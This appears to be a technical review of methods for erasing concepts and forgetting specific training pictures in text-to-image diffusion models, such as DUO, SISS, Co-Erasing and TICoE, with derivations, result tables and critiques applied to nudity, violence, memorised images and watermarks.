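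In the Concept Inversion tests, DUO produced completely corrupted pictures instead of pictures of clothed people. Park and colleagues observed that this attack was hard to block unless the output moved far from realistic images.

FID on everyday captions was 13.59 to 13.65, depending on erasure strength, compared with 13.52 for the original model and 14.07 for ESD. The CLIP score was 30.84 at the stronger setting, close to the original model's 30.95. The paper lists 19.88 for the weaker setting, very likely a misprint, since weaker erasure should not reduce the match between images and prompts so much.

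DUO blocked fewer attacks for violence, and it was harder to balance blocking them against preserving image quality, with FID at 13.37 at one strength and 18.28 at the next. Park and colleagues could not cover violence in a single training run, so they trained separately on blood, suffering, guns and horror, with 64 pairs each, and merged the results.

Park and colleagues also checked whether erasing violence had damaged pictures of things that look like blood, such as ketchup and strawberry jam. They compared each new picture with the original model's using LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. For one of these foods, the score was 0.18 at DUO's weaker setting and 0.28 at the stronger, against 0.58 for ESD. The word-based eraser SPM changed the food even less, at 0.11, but was easier to attack. They acknowledge that erasure may affect harmless things that look too similar to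 the target, and suggest including such things in the training pairs. They also warn that new attacks may succeed.

The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the preference-based approach to models that need only a few sampling steps.

DUO's loss contains no word for the target, but its data depends on one. SDEdit removed the nudity because Stable Diffusion responds to "naked" and "dressed". A negative prompt of "watermark" would probably leave a watermark in place or redraw it. Someone would have to make the counterpart images differently, perhaps with a detector and a program that paints over the mark. Erasers from 2026 also rely on counterpart images.

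### Forgetting a list of training pictures

SafeGen and DUO use examples to remove a kind of content, while *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model forget specific training pictures. Generators sometimes memorise these pictures and reproduce them almost exactly, which matters for privacy and copyright. If $X$ is the training set of $n$ pictures and $A$ is a forget set of $k$ pictures from it, the model should behave as if it had been trained from scratch on the remaining $n-k$.

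Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures moves the model in that direction, but slowly, because the loss doesn't include the forget set. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the pictures in $A$, is the obvious faster method, but it ruins the model.

A simplified case shows why. Let $e$ be the difference between the predicted and the true noise, and suppose each update could change the prediction directly. The gradient of the squared error $e^2$ is $2e$, so with step size $h$, ordinary training changes $e$ to $(1-2h)e$ and the error shrinks. Gradient ascent changes it to $(1+2h)e$, so the error grows faster the larger it gets. With $2h = 0.1$, sixty updates multiply the error by about 300. Fuchi and Takagi's loss had no upper bound either, which is why they stopped training so early.

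The damage also spreads to other pictures because the same weights denoise them all, and at large $t$ a noisy forget-set picture is almost indistinguishable from any other noisy picture. A denoiser that learns to make large errors at that noise level will make them at the start of every generation.

### Deriving the SISS loss

Alberti and colleagues start from the loss on the remaining pictures. Let $\ell(x)$ be the usual denoising loss for one picture, averaged over noise and time steps. The sum over the remaining pictures is the sum over all of them minus the sum over the forget set:

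$$L_{X\setminus A} = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{x\in X\setminus A}\ell(x) = \frac{n}{n-k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,\ell(x) - \frac{k}{n-k}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\in A}\,\ell(a)$$

The last term is gradient ascent on the forget set, but so far it only cancels $A$'s contribution to the first average.

Computing this takes two runs of the denoiser, one on a noisy $x$ and one on a noisy $a$. Importance sampling cuts it to one. The program picks one $x$ and one $a$ and, as *Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs* (2025) puts it, tosses a coin. With probability $\lambda$ it adds noise to $a$, and otherwise to $x$. The resulting noisy picture $m$ has the density

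$$q_\lambda(m) = (1-\lambda)\,q(m|x) + \lambda\,q(m|a)$$

Any $m$ could have come from either picture, given the right noise. From $x$ the noise would have been $(m-\alpha_t x)/\sigma_t$, and from $a$ it would have been $(m-\alpha_t a)/\sigma_t$. The program runs the denoiser once on $m$, compares the output with both, and corrects for the coin toss with the ratios $r_x = q(m|x)/q_\lambda(m)$ and $r_a = q(m|a)/q_\lambda(m)$. The correction is exact on average, because for any function $f$

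$$\int q_\lambda(m)\,\frac{q(m|x)}{q_\lambda(m)}\,f(m)\,dm = \int q(m|x)\,f(m)\,dm$$

Finally, Alberti and colleagues multiply the forget-set term by $1+s$, with $s>0$, so that it does more than cancel:

$$L_{\text{SISS}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{n-k}\,r_x\left\|\frac{m-\alpha_t x}{\sigma_t} - \epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\|^2 - (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,r_a\left\|\frac{m-\alpha_t a}{\sigma_t} - \epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

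On average this equals

$$L_{X\setminus A} - s\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A$$

where $L_A$ is the average loss on the forget set. SISS is therefore fine-tuning on the remaining pictures plus a controlled dose of gradient ascent.

Alberti and colleagues adjust $s$ to keep the gradient of the forget-set term at about 10% of the length of the other gradient. Even if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a small enough step still makes about 90% of its normal progress on the remaining pictures. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which keeps both ratios at 2 or below. In theory every value of $\lambda$ gives the same average, but in practice $\lambda = 1$ behaved like gradient ascent and $\lambda = 0$ like plain fine-tuning, probably because the samples that would balance the average almost never occur.

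The abstract describes SISS as the first method to unlearn data with theoretical guarantees. The guarantee covers quality on the remaining pictures. According to the appendix, the theory does not establish that the ascent term leads to forgetting, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Faces, a T-shirt and memorised pictures

The first experiment used a model without prompts that had learned from 30,000 celebrity photographs. Alberti and colleagues made it forget six of them, one at a time, with 60 updates each. To test for forgetting, they added a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, let the model remove it, and measured how similar the result was to the original with SSCD, a score for detecting copies:

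| Method | FID | Similarity to the forgotten photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| SISS | 25.1 | 0.36 |
| SISS without importance sampling | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning alone improved the model's FID by about five points more than SISS did, so the forgetting itself made FID worse. The version of SISS without importance sampling did better on both measures but takes twice as much computation. These results support an argument in *ReTrack* (2025), which proposes a rival method, that the ascent term causes the forgetting in SISS and importance sampling mainly saves time.

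The second experiment used a model trained on handwritten digits, with one picture of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1%. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its samples. After 300 updates with SISS, the T-shirt appeared in none of 30,720 samples, compared with 0.04% after ordinary fine-tuning. The Inception Score, a quality measure where higher is better, fell from 9.6 to 9.2.

SISS also made the T-shirt less probable than it was for a model retrained without it. The negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable pictures, was 8.09 after SISS and 6.17 after retraining. Alberti and colleagues count this as an improvement on retraining, but they also define the retrained model as the ideal. By that definition, SISS made the T-shirt too improbable.

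The third experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 45 prompts that make it reproduce a training picture. The researchers had only one memorised picture for each prompt, so they generated 128 pictures and used a clustering program to separate the copies from the rest. The copies became the forget set and the others became the retain set. Many prompts produced only copies, so the researchers edited those prompts by hand, for example by inserting apostrophes, until the model also produced other pictures.

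SISS succeeded for almost 90% of the prompts. Success meant no copies among 16 new pictures and acceptable image quality throughout training. But a model that still copied the picture 17% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no copies in 16 pictures.

Alberti and colleagues say that the rewording is hard to automate and that they have not studied in detail how forgetting spreads between prompts. They also note that SISS uses the copyrighted picture during training, which may not satisfy the law. The need for both sets is also a practical obstacle. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied SISS to 112 memorised pictures but had to leave nine untreated because it could not supply both sets for them.

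### One memorised picture and a watermark on thousands

Alberti and colleagues allow the model to generate a forgotten picture after erasure if it could have learned to do so from the remaining training pictures. This exception hardly matters for a memorised photograph, because the model could not have learned that exact image from the other pictures.

For a watermark, it makes all the difference. Suppose that a model learned from a million pictures, of which 110,000 have a watermark, and that someone puts 1,000 of the marked ones in the forget set. Perfect forgetting would give the model that results from training on the other 999,000. The share of marked pictures among those is

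$$\frac{109{,}000}{999{,}000} \approx 10.9\%$$

compared with 11% before. The method would have met its goal completely and the watermarks would still be there. To remove them this way, the forget set would have to contain all 110,000 marked pictures, and the model would then lose whatever else only those pictures showed.

SISS would work against the erasure in this case, because its first term keeps training the model on remaining pictures that have watermarks. The same loss might still remove a concept if no picture in the retain set contained it, but Alberti and colleagues did not test this. Neither the retain set nor the set to forget has to be the original training data, since they generated both for Stable Diffusion. *PIU* (2026) takes a step towards concept removal by adapting SISS from single pictures to a person's identity, which many pictures share.

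Whether training on a forget set captures what its pictures have in common depends partly on how many there are. Suppose each picture's contribution to the update has a shared part, the same for every picture, and an individual part that is eight times as long and points in a random direction. Averaging over $N$ pictures leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the individual part by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The two parts are then equal in length at 64 pictures, and the shared part is twice as long at 256. The factor of eight is invented, but the pattern fits Park and colleagues' finding that results improved up to 64 pairs and hardly changed after that.

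More pictures do not help when the whole set shares something that should not be erased. If every watermarked example is a photograph of a sofa, the examples share sofas as well as the watermark. Counterpart images solve this because the clean copy shows the same sofa. SafeGen's everyday photographs also help, but less precisely, since they only protect things that appear in them, which is why adding sculptures made a difference.

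SafeGen offers the most direct evidence that examples can represent a whole concept. It learned from 100 photographs and removed nudity from pictures made with thousands of prompts not used in training. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with five different random selections of triplets, between 27 and 32 exposed body parts remained each time, so the result did not depend on particular photographs.

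DUO's evidence is similar for nudity, even though all of its unsafe pictures came from the single prompt "naked". Its results on violence also suggest a limit to training on pictures. Gunshots, blood and frightened faces are related in meaning but don't look alike. The effect of the training seems to spread to things that look similar, so it may miss part of an abstract category and include part of a harmless one, such as jam.

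Alberti and colleagues' experiments provide much less evidence of this kind, as their goal would suggest. They compared each forgotten face with the same photograph, not with other photographs of the same person. On Stable Diffusion, training with a reworded prompt often also stopped the copying under the original prompt, but the picture to be forgotten was the same in both cases.

A watermark looks much the same wherever it appears, so in that respect it should be easier to erase than violence. But it is also small. In the earlier sofa example, it covered 7% of the picture, so a loss that pushes the model away from the whole image would mostly affect the other 93%.

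## Building forget sets from the model's own images, 2025 to 2026

SafeGen learned from nude photographs, and DUO from pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from the prompt "naked". The model's own images are a natural source of examples because they require no outside data and show how that model draws the unwanted feature. They cannot show features that the model is unable to draw, but those features do not need erasing.

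If a prompt produces the feature, repeating the prompt with different starting noise will generate any number of examples. No prompt reliably produces a watermark, so building a forget set requires generating many pictures from ordinary prompts and keeping the ones a detector flags.

### Screening with an imperfect detector

Liu and colleagues measured a watermark rate of 11.13%, so collecting 1,000 watermarked pictures requires generating about 9,000 images (1,000/0.1113). Li and colleagues, whose eraser Co-Erasing learns from prompted pictures, generated about one image per second on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 200 pictures that Co-Erasing needs would take about three minutes, and 9,000 images would still take only two and a half hours.

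The detector's mistakes are a bigger problem. Assume that it flags 90% of the pictures with a watermark (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of those without one (its specificity). For 10,000 generated pictures, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,113 with a watermark | 1,002 | 111 |
| 8,887 without | 444 | 8,443 |

Of the 1,446 flagged pictures, 444 (31%) have no watermark. The detector wrongly flags 1 clean picture in 20, but clean pictures outnumber marked ones by eight to one, so even this small error rate produces many false alarms.

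The share of flagged pictures that are false alarms could be higher, because the 11.13% includes clean pictures flagged by mistake. If only 7.2% of the pictures had a watermark, a detector with these error rates would flag 11.13% of all the pictures, and 42% of those flagged would be clean.

False alarms also tend to resemble each other. If the detector mistakes shop signs for watermarks, the forget set will contain many shop signs, and the eraser will learn to remove those too.

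Checking the flagged pictures by hand is probably the simplest remedy. At the pace of the students in Moon and colleagues' study, checking 1,446 pictures would take a quarter of an hour, or somewhat longer if the watermarks are faint. Choosing prompts that often lead to watermarks, as Liu and colleagues did for Geom-Erasing, also helps. If 40% of the pictures had a watermark, fewer than 8% of the flagged ones would have none. But such prompts are often about furniture or portraits, so the pictures in the forget set would share sofas and faces as well as watermarks.

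The pictures that the detector does not flag would make a good retain set. Only 1.3% of them have a watermark, and they come from the same prompts as the flagged pictures, so the two sets would differ mainly in the watermark. The sets would still match less closely than edited pairs do.

### A word and 200 pictures

Co-Erasing uses the easier method of prompting for its examples. Li and colleagues generate 200 pictures from "a photo of nudity", or 50 from "a painting drawn by Van Gogh", and discard those that a classifier rates as poor examples. The prompt "a photo of parachute" rarely produced a parachute, so they randomly added phrases such as "in the sky".

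The method extends Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which specifies its target with a word alone. Co-Erasing uses a picture as well. An image encoder and a small projection network turn the picture into four vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as the vectors for words. These go into the denoiser through a second set of cross-attention weights, and the program adds the two results:

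$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

$K$ and $V$ come from the text, and $K'$ and $V'$ come from the image. The extra parts are taken ready-made from IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets people use images as prompts. The training target is the same as in ESD, except that the condition now has two parts, $c = [c_{\text{text}}, c_{\text{image}}]$. Training still moves the model away from the difference the condition makes to the prediction, $[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t)]$.

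A picture could represent watermarks in this bracketed term, which the word could not do. If the vectors from a watermarked picture push the prediction towards a watermark, training moves the model away from it.

Each update uses one picture chosen at random from the forget set. After training, the image branch is removed and the model accepts only text, as before. The erasure must therefore transfer from predictions made with a picture to predictions made without one, just as SafeGen's had to transfer from empty prompts to real ones.

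### Filtering the picture through the word

To stop the trees in a picture of a church from interfering with the erasure, Li and colleagues filter each picture with another attention step before it reaches the denoiser:

$$c_{\text{image}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{E_{\text{image}}(X)\,E_{\text{text}}(Y)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)E_{\text{text}}(Y)$$

$X$ is the picture and $Y$ is the word for the target. In the paper's examples, the filter concentrates on the cross and the Gothic windows and leaves out the trees.

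In the formula, the picture supplies only the queries, while the keys and values come from the word. Taken literally, the formula makes every filtered vector a weighted average of the word's own text vectors, with the picture determining only the weights. This removes the trees, but it also removes anything about the target that the word does not represent, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. With "watermark" as the word, the filter would return a mixture of the same uninformative vectors that ESD started with. An unknown man's face would have no suitable word to filter with.

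An eraser for a nameless feature would therefore have to use unfiltered pictures. Li and colleagues tested several combinations on nudity. The first column of results gives the share of test prompts that still produced nudity, and the second adds the prompts that succeeded only after a search program had altered them:

| What training used | Ordinary prompts | With altered prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
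| Word only (ESD) | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| Word and unfiltered pictures | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Filtered pictures only | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
| Word and filtered pictures | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Unfiltered pictures without the word reduced the rate for ordinary prompts to 5.08%, but FID rose to 25.82. For the other concepts, using unfiltered pictures instead of the word cut the success rate with altered prompts from 32% to 2% for Van Gogh, from 54% to 28% for parachutes and from 60% to 24% for churches, but only from 36% to 30% for tench, a freshwater fish. FID worsened by 7 to 14 points for each of these concepts.

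These are the most relevant of Li and colleagues' results for a target without a name, because the eraser's training used no words. They suggest that pictures alone can specify a target, but that erasing it this way also does considerable damage to everything else shown in them. However, the pictures came from prompts that named the concept, and each target fills much more of the frame than a watermark does.

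### How well Co-Erasing worked

The main comparison for nudity included two strong competitors, SalUn and AdvUnlearn. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the target, produced nudity for 1.41% of ordinary prompts and 11.27% once altered prompts were included. The second rate is lower than Co-Erasing's 16.96%, but SalUn's FID of 53.21 shows that it badly damaged the model. AdvUnlearn, which trains against altered prompts, had rates of 7.75% and 21.13%, with an FID of 20.15.

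The methods may not have been tested on the same set of prompts. Co-Erasing's 0.85% is 1 prompt in 118, while ESD's 20.42% is 29 in 142, and the results for SalUn and AdvUnlearn also fit 142 prompts. Li and colleagues followed AdvUnlearn's benchmark and may have copied the older figures from it. Co-Erasing's lead over ESD is far too large for this to matter, but on ordinary prompts it had one failure to SalUn's two, which is not a meaningful difference.

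The paper's FID scores also call for caution. ESD's score for nudity is 17.29 in one table and 18.18 in another, and Co-Erasing's score for tench is 16.06 in one table and 18.34 in another. A gap of one or two points between methods may therefore mean little.

On the I2P prompts, many of which do not mention nudity, the original model's pictures contained 189 exposed body parts, compared with 80 for ESD and 13 for Co-Erasing. A second table for the same prompts gives different counts, 43 for ESD and 4 for Co-Erasing. In both tables, adding pictures removed more than four fifths of the exposed body parts that remained with ESD. This matters for implicit concepts because it shows that erasure learned from pictures can carry over to prompts without the target word. Adding self-generated pictures to Safe Latent Diffusion, which does not change the model's weights, also reduced the count from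 125 to 22.

Li and colleagues tried forget sets of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 images and plotted the trade-off between erasure and quality for each. They chose 200 for nudity and objects and 50 for painters. Co-Erasing probably needed more images than DUO because it has no counterpart images to cancel out the background.

In experiments on erasing objects, parts of the target sometimes reappeared. One suggested explanation is that the reference pictures never showed these parts, because the prompt does not always produce them. A forget set generated from one short prompt shows what that prompt usually produces, which may be only part of what the model can draw.

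### Generated or real examples

Li and colleagues also trained Co-Erasing on real images from a collection of explicit pictures. After this training, 14.40% of ordinary prompts still produced nudity, compared with 0.85% after training on generated pictures, and FID was 23.89 instead of 18.77. In a plot, the two sets of pictures overlapped only partly. They argue that the real pictures do not match what the model has learned about nudity, so some of the training is wasted.

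This is good evidence that the source of the pictures matters, but it doesn't show that real photographs are always worse. The real collection may also have been more varied or of lower quality. SafeGen worked well with real photographs, and Fuchi and Takagi saw little difference between real and generated images.

Another of Li and colleagues' arguments for using pictures is weaker. Using CLIP, they found that the nude pictures erased models still produced were much more similar to generated nudes than to the word "nudity". But CLIP tends to place pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space, so two pictures usually get a higher similarity score than a picture and a text, regardless of content. A fairer comparison would have included unrelated pictures and unrelated words.

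### Guns and cameras

Pictures also bring in features that the target shares with harmless things. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, erased guns with several methods and then asked each model for cameras, phones and umbrellas, which have similar shapes or which people hold in similar ways. They did the same for tench and three other sea creatures and fish. Their measure, Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP), has no published formula, but it appears to be the share of pictures in which CLIP still recognises the requested object:

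| Model | Camera (gun erased) | Phone (gun erased) | Umbrella (gun erased) | Goldfish (tench erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.54% | 97.96% | 96.30% | 98.15% |
| ESD | 68.25% | 79.59% | 92.59% | 75.93% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.68% | 53.06% | 55.56% | 48.15% |
| TICoE | 92.06% | 95.91% | 96.30% | 96.30% |

After Co-Erasing removed guns, fewer than half the requests for a camera produced one. ESD, which uses no reference pictures, did less damage. The usual quality tests would not detect this damage because their prompts describe everyday scenes, few of which involve anything like a gun. In Li and colleagues' own tests, Co-Erasing kept 98.95% accuracy on ten common kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats.

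The camera percentages for the erased models are consistent with a test of 63 pictures per model, with cameras appearing in 25 of the pictures for Co-Erasing and 58 for TICoE. The test is small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance. One published example prompt in the camera list describes a fashion portrait and never mentions a camera, which may partly explain why the original model scored less than 100%.

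### What TICoE does differently

TICoE, the method that Li, Xiong and colleagues propose, changes both the text and the way the pictures enter training. For the text, a language model writes variations on the target word, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". The text encoder converts each into an encoding $e_i$, and every update uses a new random mixture:

$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

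The weights are positive and add up to one, so the mixture lies between the original encodings. Mixing them is meant to cover many ways of describing a church without including descriptions of anything else.

The 200 reference pictures come from "a photo of gun", with extra descriptive phrases where needed. Co-Erasing turned each picture into four vectors and used them like words. TICoE instead adds noise to the picture's latent $z$, copies it at full, three-quarter and half size, and passes all three copies through a small transformer network. The smaller copies show the overall shape and surroundings, and the full-size one shows detail. The program adds the transformer's output $t'$ to the noisy latent and trains the denoiser on the result:

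$$z_{\text{fused}} = z + \lambda t'$$

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{fused}},t,\varnothing) - \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{fused}},t,e_c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{fused}},t,\varnothing)]$$

The frozen original model supplies the target, as in ESD. Li, Xiong and colleagues credit the mixture of sizes with helping the model distinguish a gun from similarly shaped objects. Cameras may also survive because of a difference in the equations. In Co-Erasing, the picture is part of the condition, so the subtraction leaves everything the picture adds to the prediction, including a dark object held in a hand. In TICoE, the picture is on both sides of the subtraction, which leaves only what the text adds, so a shape that guns and cameras share should mostly cancel.

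That also makes TICoE less suitable for a feature without a name. If the text encoding of "watermark" does not change the prediction, the bracketed term is close to zero, no matter how many watermarked pictures the forget set contains. Both methods use the concept's word to generate the pictures and again during training, but Co-Erasing could run without the second use.

In the gun experiment, TICoE and Co-Erasing both blocked guns for all ordinary prompts. With altered prompts, guns still appeared 2% of the time with TICoE and 10% with Co-Erasing. TICoE's FID was 30.86, compared with 35.94 for Co-Erasing and 31.76 for ESD.

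Some of TICoE's lead probably comes from tuning. The MCP score for guns was 92.1% at the settings Li, Xiong and colleagues chose, but fell to 71.4% when they halved $\lambda$, to 79.4% when they doubled it, and to 74.6% with 100 pictures instead of 200. They appear to have chosen the settings using the same measure and concept they used for the comparison. Even the worst of these scores is well above Co-Erasing's 39.68%, so TICoE still protects cameras better. But users with a new target probably won't reach 92% without similar tuning.

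The number of text variations also has an erratic effect. With altered prompts, the rate was 26% for 10 variations, 12% for 20, 2% for the default, 20% for 40 and 22% for 50. The default is probably 30, the number at which the encodings became stable. The 2% may partly be luck, since it is hard to see why 30 variations would work ten times better than 40.

### More prompts instead of pictures

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, agree that a single word describes a concept poorly but think the remedy is better text. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the single word with about 20 prompts that show the target in different contexts. Each is paired with a prompt for something harmless in the same context. To erase Barack Obama, training makes the new model's prediction for "Barack Obama waving" match the original model's prediction for "a man waving":

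$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\,k + c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,k + c_a)\big\|^2$$

Here $k$ is the context, $c_e$ is the concept to erase and $c_a$ is the harmless replacement. The paired prompts serve roughly the same purpose for text as counterpart images do for pictures. Both prompts contain the waving, so nothing in the pair trains the model to remove it.

A language model suggests the contexts. Pham and colleagues then generate several pictures from each prompt, run a recognition model over them, and keep only the prompts that consistently produce the target.

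They added this step to five existing erasers. In one test, they erased ten celebrities from a model at once, and a vision model rated how closely the resulting pictures still resembled them. With the added step, the resemblance score for ESD fell from 11.78% to 5.50%, while the score for 15 other celebrities, which should stay high, rose from 31.68% to 46.15%. On the I2P prompts, the number of body parts NudeNet detected fell from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 355 to 172 for AP, another of the five erasers.

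Not every result improved. For ACE, an eraser that had already removed most nudity, the count rose from 39 to 49 and FID rose from 14.63 to 16.02. UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights directly, became worse at preserving other celebrities and at erasing the video game character Mario, whose score rose from 21.78% to 26.58%. Because UCE does not use the denoiser's output, Pham and colleagues had to apply a different version of their method, which mixes a very small amount of other text into the encoding of the target.

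### Do extra words stop helping?

The opposite conclusion in the paper on Co-Erasing, that adding words soon stops helping, rests on these results for ESD. The lists ran from "nudity" alone to ten terms such as "porn", "unclothed" and "lewd":

| Words | Ordinary prompts | With altered prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| 4 | 11.02% | 58.47% | 17.22 |
| 7 | 4.23% | 38.13% | 17.52 |
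| 10 | 3.39% | 29.66% | 17.83 |

These numbers support the claim only for ordinary prompts, where going from seven words to ten made little difference. With altered prompts, the rate was still falling at ten words, and the table doesn't show where it would have stopped. Image quality fell only slightly, with FID rising by about half a point.

Using ten words worked slightly better than using one word with 200 unfiltered pictures, which gave 32.60% and a much worse FID of 22.98. Co-Erasing beat the word list only with the filter, and the filter uses the word. The case for pictures is therefore weaker than the title *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* suggests when language describes the concept well.

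Pham and colleagues' results are consistent with a plateau. Performance hardly changed when they varied the number of prompts from 5 to 50. Moderately detailed contexts worked best, while very detailed ones made erasure worse, probably because the scenery made the person less prominent. Their gains seem to come from varied contexts and matching replacements rather than from the amount of text.

TICoE's experiments support this interpretation. Li, Xiong and colleagues gave every eraser the same large set of gun prompts. ESD's rates for ordinary and altered prompts stayed at 2% and 20%, while its camera score fell from 68.25% to 60.32%. UCE resisted altered prompts better, but its camera score fell from 87.30% to 39.68%. The gun prompts weren't paired with harmless prompts in the same context, so they gave the erasers more to remove but no examples of what to keep.

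The studies of nudity allow a rough comparison between text and pictures. If only breasts, buttocks and genitals are counted, Diversified Unlearning reduced ESD's total from 178 to 98, or by 45%, and Co-Erasing reduced it from 80 to 13, or by 84%. The two groups' counts for the original model differ, 362 against 189, so their detectors had different settings and the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, pictures seem to have added something for nudity that 20 prompts did not.

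### Where varied prompts run out

Pham and colleagues' method does not suit an implicit concept because its screening step keeps a prompt only if that prompt consistently produces the target. A prompt for a sofa that produces a watermark one time in nine would fail, and so would any prompt containing the word "watermark", which would leave no usable prompts.

One test of Diversified Unlearning comes close to an implicit concept, because its prompts lead the model to draw Mario without using his name. The method's varied prompts helped less in this test than on the main Mario benchmark. They reduced AP's resemblance score from 38.13% to 33.75%, a relative fall of about 11%, compared with a fall of about a third on the main benchmark, from 12.70% to 8.60%.

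They helped more against attacks that change the noise during sampling. When such an attack targeted the ten erased celebrities, AP's score fell from 39.63% to 14.94%. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that the erasure goes deeper than breaking the link to a name.

### A forget set that changes during training

Co-Erasing and TICoE generate their pictures once, from the untouched model. Many other erasers generate new ones during training, which should keep the examples up to date as the model changes. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, point out a drawback. Write $G_\theta(x_T,c)$ for the picture that a model with weights $\theta$ makes from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$. The training objective is then

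$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[L(\theta;\,x_0)\big], \qquad x_0 = G_\theta(x_T,c)$$

The loss depends on the model's weights both directly and through the images the model generates for the forget set. Each update therefore changes the forget set as well as the model. Computing the full gradient would require backpropagating through every sampling step, which takes too much memory, so existing methods treat each new batch of images as fixed.

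The forget set also becomes less useful as erasure succeeds, because fewer of its pictures show the target. Komaei Koma and colleagues' results, from 200 prompts for nudity with 20 starting noises each, give an idea of the scale. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 3,408 of the 4,000 pictures, or 85%, while the model after ESD did so in 510, or 13%.

Suppose each update uses four random pictures and every prompt is equally likely to produce nudity. At a rate of 85%, three or four of the pictures show nudity. Once the rate falls to 13%, the average is about half a picture, and 58% of the batches contain none, so most late updates push the model away from harmless pictures. More training does not solve this, because those updates can damage unrelated abilities without removing the remaining nudity.

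Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates 20 candidates for each update and has a classifier score them. If candidate $i$ gets the score $a_i$, its weight in the update is

$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\hat Z + \gamma}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} a_j$$

Only the four candidates with the highest weights contribute. If two nudes score 0.9 and the other 18 pictures score 0.02, the mean score is 0.108. Each nude then gets a weight of about 8.3 and each other picture about 0.19, so the nudes account for nearly the whole update. If 13% of pictures contain nudity, only 7% of batches of 20 would contain none. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero when all the classifier's scores are close to zero. During training on the prompt "nudity", the average score $\hat Z$ fell steadily, as expected if the target was disappearing from the forget set.

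Komaei Koma and colleagues added this sampling to four erasers without changing their losses. The number of nude pictures among the 4,000 fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, from 1,142 to 638 for EAP, and from 693 to 326 for RECELER. They used NudeNet to choose the training pictures and a different classifier to count the results, which rules out the simplest way to inflate the improvement. FID improved for ESD and RECELER but worsened for ACE and EAP.

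For objects, the new sampling mainly helped preserve the classes that were not being erased. With RECELER, accuracy on the nine other classes rose from 72.5% to 79.9%. The sampling also made erasure slightly less complete for three of the four methods. With EAP, for example, recognition of the erased class rose from 0.0% to 1.1%.

A set generated once in advance avoids the shift, but it still contains typical examples long after the model has stopped generating them, and it may never include the parts of the concept that survive. A fresh batch could reveal leftovers such as the object fragments that remain after Co-Erasing, provided that the classifier recognises them.

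Komaei Koma and colleagues start from prompts that name the target, but their weights depend only on the classifier, so the same procedure could in principle use ordinary prompts and a watermark detector. If 11% of images had watermarks, a batch of 20 would contain about two watermarked images. Once erasure had reduced the rate to 2%, most batches would contain none, and each update would need a much larger batch.

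False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flagged pictures as watermarks became rarer. With the detector assumed earlier, 31% of flagged pictures are clean when 11% of all pictures have a watermark. That share passes one half when 5% have a watermark and reaches 73% when 2% do. Once most flagged pictures are clean, the eraser would mainly be trained to remove whatever the detector mistakes for a watermark. Weighting the flagged pictures by the detector's confidence would help if real watermarks score higher than false alarms. Otherwise, training would have to stop early, or someone would have to check the flagged pictures by hand.

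## How complete removal is judged, 2023 to 2026

Researchers often use the same detectors to select pictures for a forget set and to judge whether the erasure worked. A low detection count means the model seldom draws the feature for the test prompts, but it may still be able to draw it. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers developed stronger tests for this remaining ability.

The purpose of the erasure determines how much it matters that a model can still produce the concept. Someone who sells generated posters wants no watermarks on them, and the rate at which watermarks appear with ordinary prompts measures that directly. A company that publishes a model's weights and wants to prevent nude pictures also has to consider users who will work to get them.

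### Detector rates on ordinary prompts

Suppose a detector finds a share $s$ of the pictures that have the feature and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. The measured rate $r$ and the true rate $p$ are then related by

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The correction works only if $s$ and $f$ are accurate for the pictures being counted. Erasure changes how the pictures look, so error rates measured on ordinary photographs may not apply.

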